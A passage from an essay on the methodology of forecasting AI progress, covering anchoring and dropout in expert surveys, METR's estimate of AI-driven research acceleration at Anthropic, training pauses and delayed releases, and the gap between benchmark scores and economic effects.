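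Separating the answers given before a release from those given after it is only a partial remedy. People who reply on the first day may be keener on AI than those who reply after a reminder, so the news may not explain all of the difference between the groups. The later group can also be very small, as it probably was in LEAP's last four days. Organisers could invite early respondents to revise their answers, but those who do may not be typical either.

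### Starting values that were wrong

People tend to make estimates close to a number they were given beforehand, an effect psychologists call anchoring. AI Digest gave its respondents the current value for each question, and at least three of these values were misleading.

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Better starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 82% |
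| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI Digest did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts at each problem, but the question counted only single attempts. The revenue figure was several months out of date.

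Two of the starting values were too low, and so were the forecasts. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points on Cybench. Adding that gain to a starting value of 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The outdated revenue figure also explains only part of the error in the revenue forecast.

The later starting value for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and so was the forecast, but anchoring is a weaker explanation there. Many respondents argued that scores would soon approach the benchmark's practical limit of about 90%, and they might have said the same if the starting value had been 62%. The starting value for FrontierMath was also higher than Epoch's own measurement, yet the median forecast was almost exactly right.

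Respondents may also have misread the revenue question, which was about annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a year) rather than total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. Epoch therefore doubts that misreading explains much of the error.

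Organisers could measure anchoring directly by giving a random half of the respondents no starting value and comparing the two groups. The half without one would have to look up or guess the current value, which introduces errors of a different kind. An analyst can also adjust old answers by converting each into growth from the original starting value and applying that growth to the corrected one. For example, the median revenue answer implies growth of 3.4 times, which gives about $21.8 billion from the corrected starting value. This adjustment works only for respondents who thought in terms of growth, because someone who just found $16 billion plausible would have given the same answer with any starting value.

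### Who answers, and who stops answering

Dropout can shift the index by changing the mix of respondents. Suppose half of a 100-person panel expects HLMI in 2035 and the other half in 2055, so that the average is 2045. If 20 members of the later group leave, the average falls to 2042.5 without anyone changing their mind. That is half the shift AI Impacts found between its 2023 and 2024 waves.

Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' latest wave. The shortage may be growing as those companies publish less. A constant shortage would affect only the level of an index, while a growing one would also affect its movement from wave to wave. If company staff expect faster progress than academics do, their shrinking share of respondents would push the median HLMI date later and hide part of any real shift towards earlier dates.

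METR (2026) had a similar problem measuring how much AI tools speed up software developers. Its second experiment, which began in August 2025, required participants to do some of their work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to give up the tools. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have further changed the mix of participants. This kind of selection is likely to get worse as AI tools improve.

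Comparing answers from the same people keeps newcomers and dropouts from affecting the result. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for LEAP's question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which uses a ten-level scale of technological importance. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some individual changes were therefore much larger than the modest net change, but they mostly cancelled out.

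A matched comparison still leaves out the people who stopped answering. If they left because they found AI disappointing, the remaining members would be an optimistic group in both waves. Analysts often weight the answers so that each wave has the same shares of, say, academics and company staff. But the few company researchers who still publish and answer surveys may differ from their colleagues, and giving them more weight doesn't correct for that.

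### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent change in pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain.

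The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

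Outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

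The estimate surprised experienced forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. This is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, the result if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team working without AI. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

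One reason to expect further changes is that AI may have to speed up researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that training also depends on computing power, which has not accelerated. To double overall progress, algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of work, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, although such self-reports may share an error, as in METR's survey of AI users.

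OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives OpenAI's internal estimate as 16.4 capability-index points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's estimate is only about 17% higher, so METR's figure for Anthropic may not describe the whole industry.

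### Pauses and delayed releases

While METR was at Anthropic, safety concerns slowed work elsewhere. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), described how the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

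A training pause delays improvement, while a delayed release only hides it from the public. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported. If a benchmark forecast counts only public models, the gains from these models would not appear until release, and would then appear all at once. The forecast's exact date also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it shelved. Shelving that model could have made a forecast for the end of October wrong but made little difference to one for the end of December.

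In this invented example, an analyst predicts yearly gains on a capability index from a survey index, and refits the line after each result.

| Year | Survey index | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | – | 12 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | – | 14 points |
| 3 | 1.0 | 16 points | 27 points |
| 4 | 1.2 | 28 points | 14 points |

The first two years give a slope of 4 points per unit of the index. In year 3 AI research speeds up, and the forecast is 11 points too low. Refitting raises the slope to 15 because it attributes the extra gain to the rise in the survey index. In year 4 companies pause training, and the forecast is 14 points too high. Respondents' expectations rise only slightly between the last two surveys, but the relationship between those expectations and the outcome changes twice.

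An analyst can look for such a break by testing whether a straight trend or one with a bend better predicts results not used to fit them. Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. That test relies on scores from many AI models. A survey index with four waves has much less data, and dropping the waves from before the break would leave even less.

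Conditional questions could separate the effects of a pause from expectations about research. Suppose respondents expect a gain of 26 points without a pause and 10 points with one, and put the probability of a pause at 25%. The overall forecast is 0.75 × 26 + 0.25 × 10 = 22 points. If the pause happens, the analyst should score the 10-point forecast, since the 26-point forecast assumed no pause. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's new dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they should be scored only if none occurs. However, each year reveals only one of the two outcomes, so the record for each kind of forecast grows slowly.

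### From benchmarks to economic effects

An index that predicts benchmark scores well may predict AI's economic effects poorly. AI Digest's respondents forecast most of the 2025 benchmarks closely, but AI companies' revenue was almost twice their forecast, partly because it grew faster than they expected.

Part of the growth in AI revenue came from a change in the mix of companies. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. At the end of 2024, their revenues were about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion. If OpenAI then grew 3.5 times and Anthropic ten times, their combined revenue a year later would be $28 billion, close to the actual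 total. If both kept those rates, combined growth would rise from 4.4 times in the first year to 5.6 in the second, because Anthropic's share was larger. A forecaster who extrapolated from combined revenue could miss this increase even if their benchmark forecasts were perfect.

Performance at work can lag behind the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capability index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of models on AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that METR's staff found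 none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Companies can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. However, OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would weaken the comparison. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reporting 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

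Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, while AI systems did worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggested, so no single adjustment can turn a benchmark index into an index of economic effects. An analyst has to fit one set of weights to past revenue to predict revenue, and another to measurements of real work to predict automation. Those records are even shorter than the benchmark records. For example, OpenAI's measurements of its agents' success cover only March to October 2026.
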